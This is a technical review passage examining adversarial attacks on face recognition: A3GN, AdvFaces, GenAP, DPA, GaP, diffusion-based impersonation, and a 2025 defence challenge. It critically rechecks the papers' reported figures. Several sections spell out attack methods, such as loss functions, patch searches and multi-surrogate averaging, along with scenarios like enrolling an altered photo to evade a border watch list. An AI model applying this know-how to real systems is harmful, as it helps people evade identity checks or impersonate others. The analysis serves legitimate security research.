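Song and colleagues' measurements give little support to their claim that the changes are "quasi-imperceptible" and the faces unlikely to attract an onlooker's attention. Only 5.2% of the generated faces had a structural similarity (SSIM) above 0.9 with the original photograph. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. An altered patch that keeps its average brightness and contrast, but whose pixel values have a correlation of only 0.8 with the original ones, has an SSIM of about 0.8.

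The team objects that SSIM is not a strict measure of what people see, which is fair because redrawing a face can blur fine texture without making it look odd. But they did not ask anybody to judge the images, and they acknowledge that the generated faces slightly resemble the target, especially around the nose and eyes. In the journal version, they also mention a faint outline of the target in images made with short codes. To the extent that the altered face looks like the target, the attack resembles a morph, and the recogniser is partly responding to a likeness that a person could also see.

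The reconstruction loss may be part of the reason, because it requires only that G₂ can recover the original photograph from the altered one, not that the two look alike. When Deb and colleagues built their own version of A3GN, they could not reproduce this loss, so they instead penalised the difference between the original and altered images directly. They found that this greatly improved the images, but the average SSIM was still only 0.69.

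### What the "mAP" measures

For networks that A3GN had not trained against, Song and colleagues report a figure they call mAP instead of the share of images that passed at a threshold of 0.45. Here, mAP is the average of the shares that passed at every threshold from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. Elsewhere, the abbreviation normally stands for mean average precision, a measure of how well a system ranks its results.

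The result is roughly the mean similarity. An image with a similarity of 0.30 passes at the thresholds below 0.30 and fails at the rest, so it passes at about 30% of them and contributes about 0.30 to the average. For similarities s between 0 and 1 and a threshold τ,

average pass rate ≈ ∫₀¹ P(s > τ) dτ = E[s]

An image with a negative similarity contributes zero, so a set with many such images has an average pass rate somewhat above its mean similarity. The ArcFace results confirm the relationship, with a mean similarity of 0.559 corresponding to an mAP of 56.28% and 0.546 to 55.14%. The two figures agree to within about half a percentage point in all eight configurations that Song and colleagues tested.

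This makes it possible to check the rest of their results. Subtracting the reported gain in similarity from the mAP gives the approximate similarity between the photographs and the target before the attack. For photographs of strangers, this similarity should be close to zero.

| Network tested | Access | mAP | Reported gain | Implied starting similarity | Similarity to original photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
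| ArcFace | White-box | 56.3% | 0.530 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| SphereFace | White-box | 49.0% | 0.478 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| ResNet with softmax | White-box | 45.3% | 0.421 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| ResNet with softmax | Black-box | 17.7% | 0.082 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| SphereFace | Black-box | 12.3% | 0.110 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| MobileFaceNet | Black-box | 9.1% | 0.297 | −0.21 | 0.41 |

In the black-box rows, the generator had trained only against ArcFace. The mAP fell from about 56% to between 9% and 18%, so the average similarity to the target was at most about 0.18, far below the 0.45 needed to pass. Since each passing image had a similarity of at least 0.45, at most 39% of images (0.177/0.45) passed on the softmax network, 27% on SphereFace and 20% on MobileFaceNet. The true shares are probably much lower, because these limits assume that every other image contributed nothing to the average.

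A threshold of 0.45 could be too strict for some of these networks. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, computed the threshold that best separates matching from non-matching pairs on LFW for each of 15 networks. Converted to cosine similarity, the thresholds are about 0.34 for a softmax network, 0.35 for SphereFace and 0.21 for MobileFaceNet. *RobFR* used different copies of the networks, so the comparison is rough, but the average A3GN image would fail at those thresholds too.

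### The MobileFaceNet row

The gain and the mAP in the last row of the table are hard to reconcile. A gain of 0.297 and an mAP of 9.1% are compatible only if the unaltered photographs had an average similarity to the target of −0.21 or less. That is very unlikely, because strangers averaged 0.026 on ArcFace and 0.015 in Apila's measurements. If the photographs started with a similarity near zero, a gain of 0.297 should have produced an mAP of about 30%.

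One of the two numbers is probably wrong, but the table does not show which. The altered images were less similar to their originals on MobileFaceNet than on the other two unseen networks, which is consistent with the larger gain. The difference matters because an average similarity of 0.09 is well below the *RobFR* threshold for MobileFaceNet, while 0.3 is above it. The journal version contains the same row.

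Yang, Song and Wu also tried to improve the black-box results by training a surrogate model to imitate the target networks' outputs while the generator trained against it. The mAP rose to between 28% and 29% on the same three networks. But the attacker needs the embeddings those networks compute, so the method would not work against a system that returns only a score or a decision. The reported gains, between 0.48 and 0.52, again imply starting similarities of about −0.2, even for SphereFace, where the white-box results imply 0.01. They also found that the target's outline was more visible in these images, and left removing it to future work.

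### AdvFaces: small changes added to a photograph

A3GN redraws the face, while the generator in AdvFaces outputs a mask G(x), a pattern of small changes that the program adds to the photograph x. For impersonation, the AdvFaces generator also receives one photograph of the target. One trained AdvFaces model can handle any target, whereas A3GN needs a new model for each.

Deb and colleagues trained the generator to minimise

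L = L_GAN + 10 · L_identity + L_perturbation

L_GAN is the usual loss for realism. For dodging, L_identity is the similarity between the original and altered faces. For impersonation, it is 1 minus the similarity between the altered face and the target. L_perturbation is the larger of ‖G(x)‖, the overall size of the mask, and a constant ε. With ε = 3, a mask of size 5 gives a loss of 5, while masks of size 3 and 1 both give a loss of 3, so shrinking a mask below 3 doesn't reduce this loss. The team used ε = 3 for dodging but had to allow more change, ε = 8, for impersonation. They note that the larger value may produce an image with features of both people.

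The trained masks mostly changed the eyebrows, eyes and nose. The altered images had an average SSIM with the originals of 0.95 for dodging and 0.92 for impersonation, so by this measure the changes were much smaller than A3GN's. Generating an image took a hundredth of a second, compared with nearly 12 seconds for a many-step gradient attack.

Deb and colleagues trained the generator against one network, FaceNet, then tested its images on four others, including two commercial products. The match thresholds they used gave a false match rate of 0.1% on LFW, the collection the test photographs came from.

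| Network tested | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (used in training) | 99.7% | 20.9% |
| SphereFace | 97.2% | 20.2% |
| ArcFace | 64.5% | 24.3% |
| Commercial product A | 83.0% | 20.8% |
| Commercial product B | 60.7% | 19.9% |

The paper's abstract gives success rates "as high as 97.22% and 24.30%" for dodging and impersonation, respectively. These are the best results on unseen networks, the first on SphereFace and the second on ArcFace. On any single network, the dodging rate is 40 to 79 percentage points higher than the impersonation rate. An impersonation rate of 20% is still about 200 times the rate at which strangers match by accident at the same threshold.

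Deb and colleagues' version of A3GN did worse at impersonation, with success rates between 6% and 17%. They trained it against FaceNet instead of ArcFace, and it succeeded only 6% of the time on FaceNet itself, whereas Song and colleagues had reported nearly complete success on the network they trained against. The re-implementation probably lacked something that made the original work, so its results are weak evidence against the original.

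Both teams tested only digital files. Deb and colleagues point out that an attacker could insert an altered file between the camera and the recognition network, or in the database at enrolment. In their example, a person on a border watch list enrols an altered photograph so that their real face later matches a harmless identity.

### Why impersonation is harder

Impersonation can require a smaller change in the embedding than dodging. In one of Deb and colleagues' examples, a person's new photograph had a similarity of 0.68 with the one on file, an angle of about 47 degrees. ArcFace's threshold of 0.28 corresponds to about 74 degrees, so a dodging attack has to turn the embedding by at least 27 degrees. In an impersonation example, the attacker's photograph began at a similarity of 0.10 with the target, or about 84 degrees, so its embedding needed to turn by only about 10 degrees.

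Impersonation is harder than dodging because it has to move the embedding towards one particular point, while dodging can move it in almost any direction, as long as it ends up far enough from the attacker's own file. If an attack scattered embeddings evenly over all directions in a 512-dimensional space, nearly every one would dodge, but fewer than one in a billion would come within 74 degrees of a given target. Real faces are not spread so evenly (by definition, strangers match once in a thousand attempts at this threshold), but the asymmetry is similar.

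Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, attacked systems that return only a decision. Their search has to start from an image that already gets the decision the attacker wants. Random noise was enough for dodging, but for impersonation they started from a photograph of the target.

*RobFR* and Kilany and Mahfouz also describe impersonation or targeted attacks in general as harder. But with white-box access, the gradient gives the right direction and the disadvantage can shrink, as A3GN's near-complete success on ArcFace shows.

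A change that moves a face towards the target on the surrogate model may move it somewhere else on an unseen network. This does little harm to a dodging attack but can ruin an impersonation. In Deb and colleagues' tests, the many-step gradient attack succeeded at impersonation in 77% of cases on FaceNet, but in only 2% to 20% on the other four networks. Poor transfer cannot explain all of AdvFaces' weakness at impersonation, because AdvFaces succeeded in only 21% of cases on FaceNet, the network it was trained against. Its generator has to produce a small mask for any pair of people in a single pass, whereas the gradient attack optimises each image separately and changes it more.

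The code for the same gradient attack supported only impersonation, so Deb and colleagues tested dodging by aiming the attack at a randomly chosen other person. This fooled FaceNet in 99.7% of cases, but commercial product B in only 1.5%. The altered images had moved closer to the other person on the surrogate model, but on the product they were usually still close enough to the original person to match.

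Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern more generally in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*. Most images that succeeded at black-box impersonation still matched the attacker. A3GN's images came close to the worst outcome for an attacker on two of the unseen networks, with average similarities of 0.58 and 0.59 to the original photograph and less than 0.2 to the target.

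An attacker can optimise for both goals at once, but Zhou and colleagues found that improving one tends to weaken the other. They start with an image optimised for both, erase the parts of the perturbation where the pixel changes are smallest, and use the freed pixels for new changes that favour dodging.

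## Face-like patches and why attacks transfer between models

A3GN fooled ArcFace almost every time but largely failed on networks it had not trained against. An attacker who optimises an image against one surrogate network can exploit quirks that no other network shares. This resembles overfitting, where a model fits its training examples closely and does badly on new ones. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent this by building the patch out of facial features. They searched a face generator's latent space for a patch instead of adjusting its pixels directly.

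### Signs of overfitting

As a baseline, Xiao and colleagues built a strong attack that optimises pixels within an eyeglass-frame region. At each step, the program pastes the patch onto the attacker's photograph, applies a random transformation, and computes the surrogate's gradient. It blurs the gradient, adds it to a decaying total of earlier gradients, and moves every pixel in the patch by a fixed amount in the direction given by that total.

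The results depended on where this search began. In one test, the team optimised patches on ArcFace and tried them on CosFace, another recogniser. Impersonation succeeded in 36.8% of cases when the patch started as part of the attacker's own face, and in 49.8% when it started as part of the target's. Both versions succeeded every time on ArcFace itself.

As the team raised the limit on how much each pixel could change, success on unseen networks rose, peaked at a limit of about 40 on the scale from 0 to 255, and then fell. A higher limit still allows every patch that a lower one did, so the best available patch cannot have become worse. With the extra freedom, the search apparently fitted the patch more closely to the surrogate.

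### Searching a generator for a patch

The alternative method, GenAP, leaves the generator G fixed and adjusts only its latent code z. With a mask M that equals 1 inside the eyeglass region and 0 elsewhere, the attacker's photograph x becomes

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · G(z)

The search starts from a random code z. At each step, the program generates a whole face, cuts out the eyeglass region, pastes it onto the photograph and uses the surrogate to compare the result with the target. It then passes the gradient back through the generator to update z.

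Recognition networks have to respond to features that distinguish people, such as the shape of the eyes or the thickness of the eyebrows, but different networks need not respond alike to an arbitrary speckle. If the patch can contain only facial features, a change that raises the similarity on the surrogate is therefore more likely to raise it on other networks too.

Xiao and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on face photographs, and three recognisers: ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet. They used each recogniser in turn as the surrogate. For each goal and each photo collection, they tested 400 pairs of photographs, using the threshold that best separated matching from non-matching pairs on LFW. The table gives impersonation rates on CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-quality celebrity photographs. "Pasting" means copying the target's own eyeglass region onto the attacker, with no optimisation.

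| Surrogate | Tested on | Pasting | Pixels, from attacker's face | Pixels, from target's face | GenAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | CosFace | 37.0% | 36.8% | 49.8% | 58.3% |
| ArcFace | FaceNet | 30.0% | 27.3% | 34.3% | 46.3% |
| CosFace | ArcFace | 47.3% | 45.5% | 52.5% | 65.8% |
| CosFace | FaceNet | 30.0% | 37.3% | 41.8% | 52.5% |
| FaceNet | ArcFace | 47.3% | 18.0% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
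| FaceNet | CosFace | 37.0% | 22.0% | 33.0% | 24.5% |

GenAP beat the better pixel attack by 9 to 13 percentage points when the surrogate was ArcFace or CosFace. With FaceNet as the surrogate, GenAP did worse than that attack, and simple pasting beat both. The team's general claim that GenAP significantly outperforms pasting holds for only two of the three surrogates. Impersonation rates were lower on two commercial services than on the open networks.

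GenAP improved dodging in all six combinations. The most extreme case was attacks transferred from CosFace to ArcFace, where the pixel attack that started from the attacker's face worked for 0.25% of photographs and GenAP worked for 54%. The dodging tests had no equivalent of the pasting baseline, such as pasting on a random stranger's eye region, so they do not show how much of this success required optimisation.

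### A generator of cars

A latent code contains far fewer numbers than an image, so the improvement might come just from having fewer values to adjust. Xiao and colleagues tested this by swapping the generator's weights while keeping ArcFace as the surrogate. With random weights, impersonation succeeded in only 26% of cases on ArcFace and 1% on both CosFace and FaceNet. With weights trained on pictures of cars, it succeeded in 98.5% of cases on ArcFace, but only 10% on CosFace and 11% on FaceNet.

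The car generator has as many adjustable numbers as the face generator, and its patches fooled the surrogate almost as often, but they transferred much worse than the unrestricted pixel patches. This is the best evidence for the team's explanation because it separates the benefit of facial features from the benefit of a smaller search space.

The search space can also be too small. StyleGAN2 first converts its latent code into an intermediate code, which it feeds to every layer. Searching over the original code succeeded in only 42% of cases on ArcFace. Searching over the intermediate code raised this to 96%, and allowing each layer its own intermediate code raised it to 100%. On CosFace, the success rates for the same three searches were 11%, 48% and 58%.

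In a small printed test, one volunteer wore glasses made for three targets, and the team took 100 frames for each target from a frontal video. On CosFace, average similarity to the target was 0.12 to 0.27 for the generated patches and 0.04 to 0.18 for the pixel patches. On FaceNet, the generated patches were clearly better for one target and about equal for the other two. The test shows that the generated patches keep some of their advantage when printed, but the team reported similarities instead of success rates, so it doesn't show whether a system would have accepted the wearer.

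*AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) later extended the idea to diffusion models. A small network outputs a vector, which is added to an image's latent code in a diffusion model. The model's decoder then turns the sum into a natural-looking patch.

### Averaging over several surrogates

Another way to avoid fitting one network too closely is to optimise against several at once. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe this mathematically in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*. An altered image fits a sample of N surrogate networks and then has to work on a new network, just as a model in ordinary training fits a sample of data and then has to work on new data.

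Let L_E be the average loss over the surrogates, which the attacker can compute, and L_P the average over all networks that might be the target. A high loss means that the attack is working. If x is the image the attacker finds and x* the best one within the permitted changes, then

L_P(x*) − L_P(x) ≤ 2 · max |L_P − L_E|

The attacker's shortfall is at most twice the largest error in using the surrogates' average to estimate the true average. Yao and colleagues derived a bound on the shortfall that shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of surrogates, so using four surrogates instead of one would roughly halve it. The bound is also tighter when the surrogates are simpler and less dependent on one another. The basic result assumes that the target comes from the same population of networks as the surrogates, which an attacker cannot check for a proprietary product. The team tested small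 pictures of digits, clothes and objects, but not faces, and found that the attacks succeeded more often as they added surrogates, up to 18.

A patch with only two pixels shows how averaging works. Each gradient gives the gain in similarity to the target per unit change in each pixel. Surrogate A has the gradient (3, 4) and surrogate B has (3, −4), so they agree about the first pixel and disagree about the second. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) measures agreement by the cosine similarity of the gradients, which here is −7/25, or −0.28.

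A step of length 0.01 along A's gradient changes the pixels by (0.006, 0.008). This raises the similarity on A by 0.050 but lowers it on B by 0.014. The average of the two gradients is (3, 0), and a step of the same length in that direction raises the similarity by 0.030 on both models.

| Network | Gradient | Gain from A's step | Gain from averaged step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate A | (3, 4) | 0.050 | 0.030 |
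| Surrogate B | (3, −4) | −0.014 | 0.030 |
| Unseen network | (3, −1) | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| Unseen network similar to A | (1, 4) | 0.038 | 0.010 |

Averaging helps against the first unseen network but hurts against the one that resembles A. A single surrogate similar to the target can therefore work better than several dissimilar ones. Tong and colleagues found an example when testing digital eyeglasses on a closed-set FaceNet classifier. Glasses built using four other architectures at once dodged it in 13% of cases, or 16% when the surrogates were trained on the same photographs as the target. Glasses built using a surrogate with FaceNet's architecture but different training photographs succeeded in 90%.

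That comparison probably overstates how much it helps to know the target's architecture. The team made its closed-set classifiers by fine-tuning published networks, so a surrogate with the target's architecture probably also started from the same weights.

Attacks now commonly use several surrogates. *Adv-TGD* (2026), an attack that uses a text-guided diffusion model, optimises against three recognisers and tests on a fourth.

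### Varying the input or the surrogate's parameters

Each additional surrogate requires computing another gradient, and few suitable networks may be available to download. An attacker can instead create variety from one network, and the way that takes the least computation is to vary the input. A method called DI randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient step. Over many steps, this averages over positions and scales, which filters out changes that work only at one exact alignment. The remaining changes can still exploit quirks of the network that persist at every scale.

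Diverse Parameters Augmentation (DPA) varies the surrogate's parameters as well. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024) took a published recogniser, trained it further for 35 passes over another face dataset, and saved copies along the way. They also trained the same architecture from random parameters, again saving copies. This gives about 17 networks, and the attack averages its loss over all of them.

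DPA's second stage makes each copy harder to fool by adding small changes to its internal features at every step. These changes counter the attack, so the image has to fool the copy despite them.

The table gives impersonation rates on LFW with MobileFace as the only starting surrogate. The thresholds gave a false match rate of 0.1%, and no pixel value could change by more than 10.

| Attack | What it averages over | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet |
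|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient attack | Nothing | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% |
| DI | Resized and padded inputs | 18.4% | 97.3% | 32.9% |
| DPA, first stage only | Copies with different parameters | 35.9% | 91.3% | 67.9% |
| DPA, both stages | Copies made harder to fool | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% |

Even the plain attack succeeded in 73% of cases on IRSE50, compared with 5% on IR152. The target network can therefore matter more than the attack method, and a high success rate on one unseen network is a poor guide to the rate on another. The surrogate matters too. When Zhou and colleagues used FaceNet as the surrogate, DPA's success rates on the other three networks fell to between 43% and 65%. FaceNet was also the weakest surrogate for GenAP's impersonations.

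Saving copies during training clearly helped. The first stage succeeded on FaceNet in 68% of cases with these copies, but in only 34% with just the original network and the final copy from each training run. DPA may still not be the best use of an attacker's effort, because it needs a large face dataset and two training runs, and the team did not compare it with simply combining several published recognisers. Their main comparison with an earlier method that also varies parameters is weak, because that method succeeded on IRSE50 in only 20% of cases, far below the plain attack.

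### A forehead patch without a generator

GaP (Gaussian Patch) transfers well although its pattern looks nothing like a face. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* as a printed dodging attack. It uses only the similarity scores from a copy of ArcFace, without gradients or a generative network.

The search starts with a blank rectangle on the forehead. At each step, the program generates a batch of random elliptical spots with blurred edges, tries each one on two photographs of the same person, and keeps the spot that most lowers the similarity between them. The pattern is grey and symmetrical. The program occasionally restarts from a blank rectangle but saves the best patch so far. The paper's abstract gives a total of about 10,000 queries, but the main text gives roughly 20,000.

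Kaznacheev and colleagues then tested the patches on FaceNet and SphereFace, neither of which they had queried beforehand. The table compares the patches' digital dodging rates on LFW with those of two simpler coverings.

| Forehead covering | ArcFace (queried) | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| A stranger's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

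GaP did better on the two unseen networks than on the one it was optimised against, which suggests that those networks are easier to dodge. A stranger's forehead, with no optimisation, fooled FaceNet in 68% of cases. GaP's search added only 18 points to that, compared with 75 points on ArcFace. Pasting in any other person's features might also have achieved much of GenAP's dodging rates of about 95% on FaceNet.

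GaP's restrictions on the pattern seem to have reduced overfitting. Allowing colour lowered success by 11 points on ArcFace, the network used in the search, but by 28 points on FaceNet, which the search had not used. Removing the symmetry requirement lowered success by 15 points on ArcFace and 18 on FaceNet. The drops on ArcFace occurred because more freedom also made the search harder.

This is consistent with the car-generator experiment, because that attack aimed at impersonation, which is harder than dodging. Facial features help with impersonation because different networks respond to them in similar ways, whereas a dodging patch only has to disrupt information that many networks use. GaP's effect came mostly from the strip just above the eyebrows, and trimming the top of the patch made little difference.

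For the printed test, ten people wore the patch and walked towards a camera, indoors and in daylight. The team compared each video frame with a photo collection that included reference pictures of the wearers. ArcFace misidentified the wearer in 63% to 72% of frames, and FaceNet did so in 92% to 99%. The team did not report a printed test of the stranger's forehead or the plain rectangle, so the effect of covering the forehead is again unknown. They also acknowledge that the patch is conspicuous.

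### When only the preprocessing is unknown

An attack can fail even when the attacker has the right recognition network. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) used the same ArcFace network to build and test dodging images, and changed only the preprocessing. They ran three attacks on 3,000 photographs of 300 people, using seven face detectors and four resizing methods.

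At least 99% of the images succeeded when the attack and the test used the same detector, but success across different detectors depended on the pair. LowKey, an attack designed to protect photographs on social media, succeeded in only 22% of cases when the team built the images with the Centerface detector and tested them with one from the OpenCV software library, which is the 78-point drop in the paper's headline. LowKey images built with another detector, MTCNN, succeeded in 94% to 99% of cases on five of the other six detectors and in 66% on OpenCV's.

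Detectors draw different boxes around a face, so the same facial feature reaches the recogniser at a different size and position. The resizing method made little difference to the attack. This fits the earlier finding by Parlayıcı and colleagues that a shift of half a pixel can ruin a perturbation, since changing the crop moves the pattern and changing the resizing method mostly does not. But for images built with Centerface, the overlap between two detectors' boxes explained only 15% of the variation in how much the attack weakened.

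The altered pixels can also disturb detection. When Croft and colleagues ran MTCNN again on the finished images, its boxes shifted slightly. The average similarity of LowKey's images to the original photographs rose from −0.58 to −0.30, although the detector and the recogniser had not changed.

To fix this, the team averaged over preprocessing too. At each step, their program computed the loss for crops from five randomly chosen detectors and for four random resizings. LowKey's success on OpenCV rose from 66% to 90%. However, the program's detectors came from the same software library as those in the test, so the result does not show how well the method would work against a detector the attacker had never used.

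Croft and colleagues allowed a false match rate of 5%, so their figures probably understate how often dodging would succeed against a stricter system.

### The 2025 adversarial attack challenge

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) that tested defences against transferred attacks. Entrants built the defences and the organisers supplied the attacks. Entrants received the attack software, along with clean and altered photographs from two public collections, covering ten attack methods. They did not see the final test images, which used four methods, three of them new to the entrants. The organisers used an ArcFace surrogate that was not one of the systems under test.

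In the detection track, entrants had to tell altered images from clean ones. The winning team, BioLab, missed 0.2% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the clean images. Team-Roma wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the clean images but missed 8.7% of the attacks. Another entry labelled every image clean.

In the resilience track, entrants built recognisers meant to keep working under attack. The organisers scored each entry as (1 − equal error rate) × (1 − attack success rate). The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false match rate equals the false non-match rate.

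| Entry | Equal error rate, clean images | Equal error rate, under attack | Attack success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma | 4.1% | 25.9% | 30.8% | 0.512 |
| Gradient Ascent-0 | 12.9% | 34.4% | 35.4% | 0.424 |
| Gradient Ascent-1 | 13.1% | 34.7% | 35.8% | 0.419 |
| SaeidUCC | 39.2% | 49.6% | 52.5% | 0.239 |

Team-Roma blurred each picture slightly before passing it to FaceNet. Two gradient attacks built on the surrogate succeeded against this entry in 14% and 41% of dodging attempts, and in 6% and 20% of impersonation attempts. Cruder methods were more successful at dodging. Drawing a grid of black lines over the face worked in 71% of cases, and altering the most significant bits of the pixel values worked in 82%.

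The two crude methods don't use a surrogate model, so they can't overfit to one. They work on many networks because they destroy information that all those networks need, but a person can easily see the changes. Recognition in this track was weak even without an attack. Team-Roma's 4.1% error rate on clean images is much worse than the error rates of modern commercial algorithms, so the attack success rates may not apply to those algorithms.

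### Old networks and controlled rooms

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, collected 40 papers and found that researchers mostly attack older, well-known networks. The survey cites 26 studies for tests in a controlled laboratory and four for tests on complete systems, such as a phone's face unlock, in uncontrolled conditions.

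These experiments often used supposedly unseen networks to tune the attacks. Xiao and colleagues chose a pixel limit of 40 for their baseline because it worked best on FaceNet and CosFace, two of the networks they then reported as black-box targets. This choice favoured the baseline, so it does not explain GenAP's advantage. But an attacker cannot tune an attack this way against a real system without querying it.

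*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) notes that several transfer studies test images with fractional pixel values, which ordinary image files cannot hold, and recommends saving the images as PNG or JPG files before testing them.

The larger gap is that researchers usually vary one unknown at a time. Croft and colleagues changed the detector but kept the same recogniser. Zhou and colleagues changed the recogniser and tested only digital files. GaP's printed test used a real camera and an unseen recogniser, but the attackers still knew which detector would crop the face.

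## Impersonation with diffusion models and tests on commercial services

GenAP searched a face generator for a single patch. With a diffusion model, an attacker can redraw the whole face and still get an image that looks like a natural photograph. The attacker starts with a picture of one person, the source, and tries to alter it so that people still see the source but a recogniser matches it to somebody else, the target.

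### Steering the denoising

*Adv-Diffusion* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) steers an existing latent diffusion model without retraining it. An encoder compresses the photograph into a small grid of numbers, the model adds and removes noise on that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture.

The program adds noise to the compressed source and removes it again over 45 steps. At each step it estimates what the finished picture will look like, uses a surrogate recogniser to compare that estimate with the target, and nudges the grid z in the direction that raises the similarity:

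zₜ₋₁ ← zₜ₋₁ + wₜ · ∇ S(D(z̃₀), target)

Here z̃₀ is the estimate of the noise-free grid, D is the decoder, and S is the similarity. The weight wₜ shrinks as the noise falls, so the largest nudges come early, when the model still has many steps left to work them into a plausible face.

To keep the source recognisable to people, a second network outlines features such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and the diffusion model receives these features as a fixed condition. The model tends to leave them unchanged, so most of the change falls around them. Liu and colleagues argue that people rely little on hair and background to identify someone, while recognition networks respond to both.

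### An adapter for each pair of faces

*Adv-TGD*, which Omid Ahmadieh and Nima Karimian introduced in June 2026, changes the model's weights instead of nudging each step. It builds on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public text-to-image model whose own weights stay frozen. For every pair of source and target, the program trains a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of extra weights. Where the model has a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

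W + (α/r) · B · A

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Ahmadieh and Karimian set r to 16, so a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix needs 32,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. The adapters are in the cross-attention layers, where the model combines the picture with the text.

Each training step works as follows:

1. The program compresses the aligned source photograph and adds a fixed amount of noise.
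2. The adapted model predicts the noise, and the program uses the prediction to estimate a clean face in a single step.
3. The program blends this estimate with the compressed source, M · new + (1 − M) · source, where the mask M is near 1 on the face and 0 elsewhere.
4. It decodes the blend, shows the picture to three surrogate recognisers and updates the adapter.

The mask covers the area from the eyes to the jawline, plus the pixels that most affect the similarity to the target computed by the surrogate models. After 65 training steps, the program blends the finished face back into the original photograph. The whole process takes about 88 seconds per pair on a data-centre graphics processor.

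The adapter is trained with several losses, including the usual noise-prediction error, limited to the face. The identity loss averages max(0, τ + Δ − s) over the surrogates, where s is the similarity to the target, τ is the surrogate's match threshold and Δ is a small margin. With τ = 0.167 and, say, Δ = 0.05, a similarity of 0.10 gives a loss of 0.117, and any similarity above 0.217 gives a loss of zero. Another loss rewards moving the embedding along the line from source to target, and another penalizes similarity to the source.

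The method adds text guidance late in training. The model LLaVA describes the target's photograph in a phrase about features such as skin, eyebrows and nose, and the last loss rewards faces that fit this description. Text matters less than the method's name suggests. In a test on the recogniser IR152, dropping the text loss lowered the success rate from 91.0% to 87.8%, while dropping the penalty for resembling the source lowered it to 84.6%. Limiting the mask to the most sensitive pixels lowered it to 77.5%.

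### Success rates on four recognisers

Ahmadieh and Karimian took 1,000 photographs from each of two collections, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, and split each set into five groups of 200, one per target. Each of the four recognisers served in turn as the unseen one. The table gives impersonation rates on CelebA-HQ, and its last column gives the average over both collections.

| Method | Type | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | MobileFace | Average |
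|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | – | 2.1% | 5.6% | 0.8% | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| TIP-IM | Noise | 40.0% | 55.6% | 37.9% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| P3-Mask | Noise | 71.3% | 80.9% | 58.4% | 67.6% | 69.6% |
| CLIP2Protect | Make-up, GAN | 46.2% | 78.5% | 41.3% | 71.4% | 61.2% |
| DiffAM | Make-up, diffusion | 62.1% | 87.0% | 61.1% | 82.0% | 74.5% |
| Adv-Diffusion | Diffusion | 51.3% | 79.2% | 33.9% | 68.7% | 57.1% |
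| DiffAIM | Diffusion | 80.6% | 90.4% | 64.1% | 93.1% | 82.9% |
| Adv-TGD | Diffusion | 90.6% | 94.8% | 63.4% | 96.2% | 85.9% |

Most of Adv-TGD's lead over DiffAIM comes from IR152. On FaceNet, Adv-TGD does slightly worse than DiffAIM, and more than a third of its images fail to fool the model.

The row for unaltered photographs checks the thresholds. These are pairs of different people, and the thresholds should accept 1% of them, but MobileFace accepted 13.6%. With only five targets, one face that resembles many others could raise the figure a lot. Still, Parlayıcı and colleagues found a similar problem with far more pairs. On whole CelebA-HQ photographs, the thresholds common in this literature accept between 1.5% and 8.9% of pairs of different people.

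Small differences between methods mean little, because the same method can score very differently in two papers. TIP-IM scores 37.9% on FaceNet and CelebA-HQ in the table above, but 11.5% in *Flux-Guard* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for protecting photographs. The two teams used different targets.

This kind of attack can work without a diffusion model. In *Transferable Adversarial Face Attack with Text Controlled Attribute*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) guided a GAN with text and got rates close to Adv-Diffusion's on most of the four recognisers. Adv-TGD's higher rates may be due more to its separate optimisation for every pair than to the type of generator.

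### How much the face changes

*Adv-TGD* measures image quality with SSIM, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and the Fréchet inception distance (FID). PSNR depends on the average squared pixel error, and higher is better. FID compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, and lower is better.

| Method | FID | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 38.7 | 33.2 dB | 0.924 |
| Adv-Diffusion | 22.6 | 27.9 dB | 0.805 |
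| DiffAM | 26.1 | 20.5 dB | 0.886 |
| DiffAIM | 23.2 | 24.4 dB | 0.739 |
| Adv-TGD | 25.9 | 28.2 dB | 0.981 |

A PSNR of 28.2 dB corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 10 on the scale from 0 to 255. The paper's abstract gives 27.15 dB, which would be an error of about 11. The SSIM of 0.981 can overstate how well the face is preserved, because it covers the whole photograph and the mask leaves the background nearly untouched. If 60% of a picture were unchanged, the face could have an SSIM of 0.95 and the whole picture would still have one of 0.98.

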